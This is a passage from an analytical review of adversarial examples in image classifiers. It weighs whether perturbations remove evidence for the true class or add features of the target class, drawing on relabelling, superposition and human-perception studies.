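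The paper gives no overall share for the three types, and one would be hard to interpret because adding a constant to every logit can change the type without changing the label or probabilities. Suppose the network added 0.5 to all its logits for the version with one square undone. Undoing that square would then raise the teapot logit by 0.7 and lower the vase logit by 0.3, making the square suppression-dominated. The two effects would still total 1 point, because their total is the change in the gap between the two logits. Xu and colleagues' measure of how much a square matters is therefore sound, but the split between taking away and adding depends on a constant that has no effect on the network's probabilities. Measuring both logits against the average of the other classes would remove this dependence.

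### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Scores alone can't show whether a perturbation that raises the "vase" score has anything in common with real vases. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training a new network on the perturbed pictures.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" proposes that ordinary photographs contain patterns that are useful for telling classes apart but too faint or strange for people to notice. In a two-class problem where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to every picture. Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust. Because networks are trained for accuracy, they will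 use both kinds.

For the main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training picture and used PGD to perturb it until a standard ResNet-50 tended to classify it as a different, target class. They limited the combined size of the changes to 0.5, which would be about 2 brightness steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. They then relabelled the picture as the target class, so a dog perturbed towards "cat" still looked like a dog but was labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

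In one version, they chose each target class at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so they labeled every dog "frog". They repeated both versions with a simplified ImageNet whose classes are nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Simplified ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
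| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The second network had never seen a cat labeled "cat", except by chance in the random version, so it could not have learned what real cats look like if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to disrupt one network. Most likely, the perturbation added something to the dog picture that real cats also have.

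The next-class version is the stricter test because every dog in the training set had the label "frog", so a network that relied on what people can see would label ordinary dogs as frogs. On the test pictures, the new network gave the shifted label 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time. In a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with a network trained to resist them. A new network trained on the results gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%, so it had learned the visible objects instead. The perturbations therefore have to come from a network that uses non-robust features, and relabelling alone doesn't produce the effect.

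This result strongly supports the shared-features account of adversarial mistakes, at least for standard attacks. The new network could not have learned much about frogs from images that had only lost evidence for "dog". But the experiment measures only what a new network can learn from the perturbed pictures. It doesn't show how much evidence for the original class the attack also removed, or whether the label would have changed without that removal.

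A companion experiment supports the idea that these features make networks vulnerable. The researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep the features an attack-resistant network uses and to stop other features from predicting the label. A network trained normally on these pictures scored 85.4% on ordinary test pictures and 48.2% when an attacker could make changes half the size of those above. A network trained normally on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 4.5%.

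### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, agreed that standard attacks find such features but showed that an attack can also work without them. He trained eleven ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and attacked one of them. At each step, his method changed the picture to push that network towards the target class while keeping the other ten at the true class. Features that real members of the target class share should affect all eleven networks, so this method should avoid them.

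He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The figures below are for attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

| | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Freshly trained network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Student network gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
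| Student network gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows concern a new network trained on the perturbed, relabelled pictures and tested on ordinary ones. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned only to label things that look like dogs as frogs, even though the first network had given the perturbed pictures the target label almost every time.

The result refutes the claim that every successful perturbation contains usable features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never made that claim, and their paper does allow for other causes. The result leaves intact their claim that useful non-robust features exist and that standard attacks exploit them. They also saw Nakkiran's result as further support for their earlier finding that the network designs that learned most from the perturbed pictures were also the ones the original attack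 fooled most often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, since networks learn nothing from them and they fool no other network.

His method of keeping ten networks at the label "dog" may strengthen the features that all of them use to recognise dogs, as well as avoiding frog features. A student network would then find it even easier to associate dogs with the label "frog". The 2.5% therefore shows that the student learned nothing useful about frogs overall, but it is weaker evidence that the perturbation contained no frog features.

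His second example doesn't have this problem. The pictures are plain black or plain white squares with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could tell the two apart even after changes almost large enough to turn one grey. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changes about a ninetieth as large as those the simple classifier could withstand were then enough to flip the network's label for almost any test picture. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had apparently learned to react to tiny differences that have nothing to do with black or white.

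Nakkiran's response was part of a published exchange about the original paper. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, notes that even researchers who were sceptical at first replicated the main result and extended it. For example, when Nakkiran used a standard attack, his student network scored 23.7% on ordinary pictures, lower than in the original experiment but more than double the rate from guessing.

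### The labels that networks fall back on

Researchers can also learn what a perturbation adds by testing the altered image on a network the perturbation wasn't designed for. If the perturbation contains features of the target class, this second network should often choose that class. If the perturbation mainly weakens the true class, the second network should choose the class it ranked just below the true one in the original image.

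Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels a network gives to images perturbed using a different network. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, attacked them using one network at a time, and collected 289,244 cases in which the perturbed picture fooled another network. In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was among the fooled network's top five for the original photograph, and in 59.6% it ranked second or third, behind the correct label.

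The wrong labels also tended to be closely related to the right ones. Perturbed photographs of dogs and other canines received another canine label 84.6% of the time, although a wrong label chosen at random would be a canine only 13% of the time. For cats and other felines, the figures were 51.3% and about 1%.

That pattern fits the missing-features account better than Ilyas and colleagues' results do. When a perturbation blurs the difference between two terrier breeds, the runner-up can become the top label without its logit rising, as great white shark did when the hammerhead's head was hidden. But a small rise in the runner-up's logit could also make it the top label, so the labels alone can't rule out added features. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't report how the logits moved. They also allowed changes of up to 38 brightness steps in one of their two attacks, nearly five times Nakkiran's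 limit, and larger changes may do more general damage to the picture.

On data with fewer classes, a second network makes the same mistake as the first much more often. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested pairs of networks on three datasets with ten classes each. When a perturbed picture fooled the second network, that network usually gave it the same wrong label as the first had. Across pairs of networks, the share of pictures that fooled the second network had a correlation above 0.99 with the share that produced the same mistake in both.

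Part of the difference from ImageNet may come from the choice of target. When a network has a thousand labels, many of the wrong ones are similar to the right one, and an attacker who picks a dissimilar target has to push the image much further. When Waseda and colleagues tested a dataset of 100 aircraft types, untargeted attacks still produced the same mistake at a high rate, while targeted ones did so less often. An untargeted attack can push the image toward whichever wrong class is closest, and that class is likely to be the same for two networks.

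However, even two networks that had the same design and started from the same weights made different mistakes on about 20% of the pictures under one simple targeted attack. Larger perturbations produced more shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues suspected that one picture could contain hidden features of two wrong classes, and that each network relied more on a different class's features. To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures so that one network would assign each picture to one randomly chosen class and a second network would assign it to another. This worked for over 90% of the pictures. They then ran the relabelling experiment twice on the same pictures, once with each set of wrong labels.

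| Networks attacked | Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's target | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First network's target | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Second network's target | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In seven of the eight cases, the new network did far better than chance on ordinary pictures, so the same picture can contain usable features of two classes it doesn't show. The exception is a ResNet-18 that learned nothing from the features aimed at VGG-16. A new VGG-16 learned a great deal from those features, so how usable a feature is apparently depends on the network's design.

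The researchers also computed perturbations on two networks at once, which should favour features that both use. Out of 5,000 pictures, 842 caused the same mistake in a third network, up from 426 when the perturbations were computed on one network. But the attack failed on the original network nearly five times as often.

### Storing five features in two numbers

So far, each feature has either been in the picture or not, but the way networks store features adds another possibility. Real networks have more features to track than they have neurons, and they seem to store them as overlapping combinations of the same numbers, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with the more convenient case in which every neuron responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red.

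If a layer outputs only two numbers, we can draw its output as a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature has its own direction, an arrow of length 1 from the centre. When a feature is present, the point moves along its arrow, and when several are present, the movements add up. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. This works perfectly for two features whose arrows are at right angles, because moving along one arrow doesn't change the reading on the other.

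Now put five features on the same sheet, evenly spaced around a circle in the order vase, teapot, frog, ship, hummingbird. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees). It subtracts 0.81 from the readings of the other two. In general:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ cos(angle between i and j)

where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is really present, and the sum runs over the other features. The sum is the interference.

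Suppose the picture shows a teapot at full strength. An attacker adds hummingbird features at a strength of 0.7 and changes nothing else.

| Feature | In the altered picture | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Teapot | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Ship | 0 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Hummingbird | 0.7 | −0.81 | −0.11 |

If the label is the class with the highest reading, it is now "vase". The teapot features add 0.31 to the vase reading, and the hummingbird features add 0.22. The teapot reading falls by more than half, although every teapot feature is still there. With five numbers instead of two, all the arrows could be at right angles. The readings would then be 1 for teapot, 0.7 for hummingbird and 0 for everything else, so the label would stay "teapot".

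A person would notice such a large increase in the hummingbird feature, but a real layer has hundreds of numbers and may store thousands of features. If 200 features each overlap with vase by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds a full point to the vase reading. This rarely happens with ordinary pictures, because most features are absent from any one picture and the remaining overlaps tend to be small. An attacker, however, can search for a combination of features whose overlaps add up.

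### Experiments on interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Overlap between features causes less error when the features appear rarely, so the researchers increased this overlap, called superposition, by making features rarer. As superposition increased, small perturbations generally caused larger errors, except for a temporary dip when networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Training the networks to resist perturbations reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the resistant one.

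Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used indirect measures for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the last group of layers, ordinary pictures activated about 126 of these features on average, compared with about 351 for pictures perturbed with PGD and about 128 for pictures perturbed with a weaker, one-step attack.

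The near tripling of active features is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong attack mainly removes evidence. Interference should also produce such an increase, since the attack has to nudge many unrelated features. But the autoencoder had learned to describe the activity that ordinary pictures produce, and it might need more features to describe any unfamiliar pattern. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether the network became easier to fool.

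*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem in which the right answer is always known. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most. The network must compress this information into fewer numbers than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's label without changing which class has the most evidence.

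For this network, they derived the most efficient perturbation:

change to input i ∝ vᵢ · (w_target − w_true)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, and the w's are the directions it uses to read the two classes. The attack should alter every input whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two w's, including evidence for unrelated classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula predicts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0, the match was 0.97 with 6 classes stored in 2 numbers and 0.92 with 90 classes stored in 30. PGD follows the same slope that the formula describes, so this agreement is not very surprising.

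Without compression, the network had one number for every class and stored the classes at right angles. All 1,000 attempted attacks on it failed at every size the researchers tried. The only way to change the label was to give another class more evidence, which also changed the correct answer.

The results from the toy networks also suggest why some perturbations fool networks they weren't made for. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred to another network. When certain classes tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Nakkiran's perturbations might exploit overlaps that exist in only one network, but neither team tested this.

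Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the scoring step. For each attack, they compared the actual change in each class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps between the classes' weights. They left out the true class and the target, which would match automatically. When an attack changed the label from "truck" to "car", for example, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The right half of the table covers CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

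| Numbers per class in the narrow layer | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 correlation | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.48 | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.42 | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.34 | 70.2% |

The match improves as the layer gets narrower, as the theory predicts. The highest figure comes from a network that represents ten classes with only two numbers and mislabels two fifths of ordinary pictures. With two numbers, an attack has few directions to move in, so some agreement is probably unavoidable. The CIFAR-100 networks are a fairer test because their accuracy hardly depends on the width of the layer. They show the same trend, but it is weaker.

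Even without a narrow layer, common training settings that keep weights small can make a network use only a few of its available directions. As the researchers strengthened one such setting in a CIFAR-10 transformer, the number of directions that mattered fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary or that it explains most attacks.

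The results from their transformers don't show whether overlap is accidental or reflects real similarity, though. The directions for "cat" and "dog" were close together in the trained networks, presumably because cats and dogs look alike. When an attack on a cat also raises "dog", the cause may be features the animals share, such as fur and ears. In the toy network, by contrast, any overlap comes only from lack of space.

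### A vase reading without a vase

In the five-feature example, the picture has every feature a teapot should have and none that vases have, so the missing-features account wrongly predicts that the classifier will answer "teapot". The shared-features account does somewhat better, since the classifier does count hummingbird features slightly in favour of "vase". But the classifier does this only because two arrows happened to end up close together on a crowded sheet, which could happen even if no vase in the training pictures had anything in common with a hummingbird.

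If networks had more capacity, the interference between vase and hummingbird should disappear, but a feeder would still count as evidence for "hummingbird" until the training images changed.

Interference also complicates the conclusion from Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a student network can learn from perturbed pictures because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. If the student stores its features in a similar arrangement, traces of hummingbird will also move its activity towards the vase direction. Training it to label the picture a vase would then strengthen the connection between that direction and the label, and the student would recognise real vases without having seen any of their properties. On this reading, the 63.3% result is evidence that networks store features in similar ways, but not necessarily that the perturbed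 pictures resemble the target class.

The repair test could distinguish the cases in a toy network, where every feature is known. Restoring teapot features would do nothing, because none are missing, and there would be no vase features to erase. Removing the traces of hummingbird would bring back the label "teapot". In a real network, this removal would lower the vase reading, and an experimenter who measured only that reading could easily conclude that the picture had contained part of a vase.

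## Whether people see the other class in adversarial images

People can independently check whether a perturbation adds anything vase-like to a picture of a teapot, because they learned what vases look like without the network. A perturbation that adds vase features people recognise should shift their answers towards "vase", whereas one that only spoils the picture should lead to more mistakes of every kind.

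We learn more when people's answers lean toward the target class than when their answers don't change. Unchanged answers could mean that the perturbation contains no features of the target class, or that it contains only features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, which people don't notice.

The answer choices people are given also affect the results. If people must label a degraded picture of a dog as either "dog" or "cat", all their mistakes will be "cat", even if the picture looks nothing like a cat.

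### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, tested 38 people on three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They computed perturbations that pushed ten networks at once towards the other class in the pair, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool a viewer it wasn't designed for. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does, so that the perturbations wouldn't depend on detail that people never see.

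Each picture appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds before a high-contrast pattern replaced it. With unlimited time, people label such pictures almost perfectly, which would hide a small effect.

Any added noise makes a briefly glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so the researchers needed a better control than clean pictures. They turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the labels given by networks that weren't used to create it for fewer than 1.5% of the pictures. Most people did worse with the upright version than with the flipped one: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables.

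The harm therefore depends on how the perturbation lines up with the picture. That would also be true of a perturbation that only removed evidence. For example, a smudge might cover a dog's snout, but if the perturbation were flipped upside down, the smudge might land on the carpet instead.

In another condition, the researchers left the true class off the list of answers. For example, people saw a picture of something other than a spider or a snake, perturbed towards one of those two classes, and had to choose between them. Both answers were wrong, so degrading the picture couldn't produce more mistakes. The researchers perturbed equal numbers of pictures towards each class, so someone who simply preferred "snake" would match the target half the time. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target significantly more than half the time.

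Removing evidence for the true class would give people no obvious reason to prefer one wrong answer over the other, so this condition favours the shared-features account. It is not conclusive, because a perturbation towards "snake" might also have removed whatever looked like a spider.

Elsayed and colleagues informally looked over the perturbed pictures and noticed that some changes broke up the object's edges, while others strengthened edges, created new ones or altered the texture. Breaking up an edge removes evidence and creating one adds it, much like the mixture of suppression and promotion that Xu and colleagues measured inside networks. One picture of a cat looks like a dog even when viewed for a long time, although the cat's long white whiskers are still visible. Most of the other pictures fooled people only when they had little time to look.

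### Two versions of one photograph

Several of the same researchers returned to the question with a larger team in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Its first experiment has the same 38 participants, divided among the three pairs in the same way, so it appears to report the 2018 data again rather than a replication. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval).

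Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the altered pictures may merely have been poorer examples of their true class. People also had only two answers to choose from, so they could not report a third class. The perturbations were large, at up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, and might have hidden important parts of the object. When 50 other people judged the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%), possibly because the upright one hid such parts.

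The next three experiments used much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. On each trial, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions had the same obvious content, so it couldn't guide their choice.

| Experiment | First version | Second version | Question | Participants | Lean above 50% |
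|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cat, altered to be more cat-like | Same cat, altered to be less cat-like | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Omelette, altered towards "cat" | Same omelette, same perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Omelette, altered towards "cat" | Same omelette, altered towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? (or a truck) | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

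The cat and the omelette are examples of the several photographs and classes used, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In all three experiments, people's responses tended in the direction the networks predicted.

The result of Experiment 2 fits both accounts. One version may have gained cat features, or the other may have lost them. The perturbation might also have sharpened the cat in one version and blurred it in the other.

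Experiment 3 starts from a picture that isn't of a cat, so there is little cat evidence to lose. The mirrored perturbation has exactly the same strength and statistics as the original. It is a stricter control than the upside-down flip because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than its top and bottom. In a separate check, people still found the version altered towards "cat" more distorted than the mirrored one, but the researchers found that distortion didn't explain which version people chose as more cat-like.

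Experiment 4 distinguishes between the accounts best because it doesn't need that check. Suppose the version altered towards "cat" looks more damaged, and a participant always picks the more damaged picture. That person will pick it whether the question is about cats or trucks, so they will match the networks' prediction on one question, contradict it on the other, and score 50%. Always picking the sharper picture also scores 50%. People can score above 50% only if their choices change with the question.

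Both versions also resemble an omelette less than the original image does. That loss gives people no reason to see more of a cat in one and more of a truck in the other, so the missing-features account predicts no tendency to do so.

Experiment 4 has two weaknesses. Asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is strange, and people may have interpreted the question differently. The choice of classes is probably a bigger problem, because all four pairs matched an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock). A perturbation that added vaguely furry texture or soft curves could make people more likely to choose the image perturbed toward "cat", even if it contained nothing specific to cats. Elsayed and colleagues did use closely related classes, but only with brief viewing and much larger changes to the images.

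### From a slight lean to a wrong label

People's tendency to choose the predicted version grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was present even when no colour value changed by more than 2 steps. At that size in Experiment 4, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People rarely mislabelled pictures shown one at a time, even at 16 steps.

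This is still evidence that the perturbations contain more than quirks of the networks used to make them. If two unrelated features happened to overlap inside one network, an attack that exploited the overlap shouldn't make an omelette look more like a cat to a person.

People's lean toward the other class doesn't show that the features they notice change the network's label. The network may respond to the same cat-like traces but give them far more weight than people do. Or the traces may be a by-product that adds a little to the "cat" score, while patterns invisible to people account for most of the increase. Pictures that swayed people more also tended to sway another network more, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29.

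Nakkiran's perturbations would make a useful comparison because they fool one network while avoiding features that ten others use. If people did not favor the target class when judging these images, that would show that a network can make the mistake without any trace of the target class that people can detect.

The human studies may also have used perturbations that were unusually likely to affect people. Both teams attacked several networks at once, and Elsayed and colleagues kept only the images that fooled all or most of them. An attack on a single network may contain less that people can see.

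In their fifth experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues altered each photograph towards the same class twice, once with a convolutional network and once with a vision transformer. They then asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. People picked the transformer's version about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges in its perturbation.

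Perhaps people respond mainly to changes in contours. But both versions targeted the same class, so in this experiment, unlike in Experiment 4, someone who always picked the more noticeable alteration could have produced the same result.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine had labeled a picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that a computer evolves until a network confidently labels them. One is an orange-yellow blob that a network labeled a bagel. Other pictures were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with misleading surface textures.

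Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments and mostly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed.

| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
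| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine to choose from | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

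The third row shows why the two measures differ so much. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine about once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this measure. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

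Agreement of 10% is about five times what guessing would produce, so the images gave people some information about the machine's labels. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using broad cues such as colour and curvature to rule out unlikely answers. They tested this with ten of the fooling images and 200 new participants. Half the participants chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and they agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. The other half chose among labels that all suited the picture. For a fluorescent orange curve that the machine had labelled "volcano", the options were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

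Agreement depended just as much on which images people saw. When Dujmović and colleagues used the least convincing fooling image for each class, agreement fell below chance, although the network was equally confident about those images. They also generated new static-like images for two networks, and people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance. Even when at least nine of ten networks gave an image the same label, people who were offered suitable alternatives agreed with the networks less often than chance.

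Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection, so they also offered the machine's second choice as the alternative. But the network was usually over 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice wasn't necessarily the label people would find most tempting.

Most of these pictures show no object, so they can test only whether a confident label comes from something people can see, not the missing-features account. For many of them, it partly does, since an orange curve looks more like a volcano than a penguin. But the network picks "volcano" from a thousand classes, and whatever it uses to narrow the choice that far seems invisible or meaningless to people.

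The altered digits, which do have a true class, gave one of the weakest results in the table, at 16% against 11%. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could decipher the best-known kind of adversarial photograph, such as a panda that a network labels a gibbon after tiny changes to every pixel. They suggested that limits of the eye or the screen might explain this, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

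### The original object inside the perturbation

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found traces of the right class, whereas the experiments above looked for traces of the wrong one. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Averaging cancels the noise specific to each network and keeps what the perturbations have in common.

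When the attack could produce any wrong label, the averaged perturbation often looked like a faint negative of the original object. Adding it to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. In one example, a network's label changed from "tree frog" with 87.5% confidence to "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence. Attacks towards a chosen class more often produced features of that class, which Menn and colleagues call generation.

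To test the masking effect, they showed people only the perturbations, with the contrast turned up, and asked which of 20 classes each came from. People got 80.7% right, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, a network not used in the attack, got 56% right on the averaged perturbations but only 5.5%, close to guessing, on perturbations from a single network.

This is the clearest support from human viewers for the missing-features account, although the recognition test is weaker evidence than it seems. An attack that changes a frog's pixels more than the background will leave a frog-shaped outline whether it weakens the frog's features or adds others over them. People's answers therefore show where the attack changed the image, but not whether it weakened features or covered them. The reversed contrast is better evidence of removal, but the participants' task didn't measure it.

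Menn and colleagues separated the part of each perturbation that covered the object from the part that covered the background. Four test networks labelled 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Perturbing only the object lowered their accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while perturbing only the background lowered it to between 61% and 69%. The part covering the object therefore reduces accuracy more, at least for these averaged perturbations.

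### When people do change their answers

Later experiments produced much larger effects on people by using different networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made perturbations with attack-resistant networks. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine answers, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". If a perturbation only made a picture harder to recognize, people's mistakes should be spread across the eight wrong answers.

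At the largest size in the main comparison, the resistant network's perturbations towards a particular class led people to choose that class about 60% of the time, against 11% for guessing. If people had always misidentified the original animal and spread their mistakes evenly, they would have chosen the target only 12.5% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network did not steer people towards the target class, and neither did blending in a real photograph of that class. When the resistant network's perturbations were meant only to disrupt the original label, they stopped people from giving that label in about 90% of cases.

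Gaziv and colleagues allowed changes equivalent to about 20 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. That is under a quarter of the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs, but it is enough to draw visible parts of another animal, such as a dog, so someone who then answers "dog" may not be making a mistake. The result strongly supports the shared-features account for attacks on resistant networks. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, whose perturbations did not change people's choices.

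*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) comes closest to counting both kinds of change by eye. Its attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network still mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures when attacked with changes of up to 8 steps. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those pictures.

| What the raters found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
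| True class still recognisable | 1,902 | 72% |
| No clear object ("ambiguous") | about 443 | 17% |
| Clearly shows a wrong class ("deceptive") | about 284 | 11% |

For the deceptive pictures, most of the human raters gave the same wrong label as the network, as the shared-features account predicts. The ambiguous pictures look more like cases of missing features. But in nearly three quarters of the network's errors, the raters could still find the true class, so what they saw doesn't explain the network's answer. The network mislabelled about 630 of the test pictures before any attack, so some of the 2,629 were probably difficult from the start. These proportions are rough estimates because there were only four raters, three of them from the team.

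Training a network to resist attacks doesn't make it classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two resistant networks confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answers at least 85% of the time.

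The figures near 50% are weaker evidence that the networks don't match people than they seem. The two networks always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. But one network could have matched people much better than the rest, and none did.

The 17 other resistant networks that Reznik and colleagues hadn't used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, but pictures chosen to make four resistant networks disagree would probably make others disagree too.
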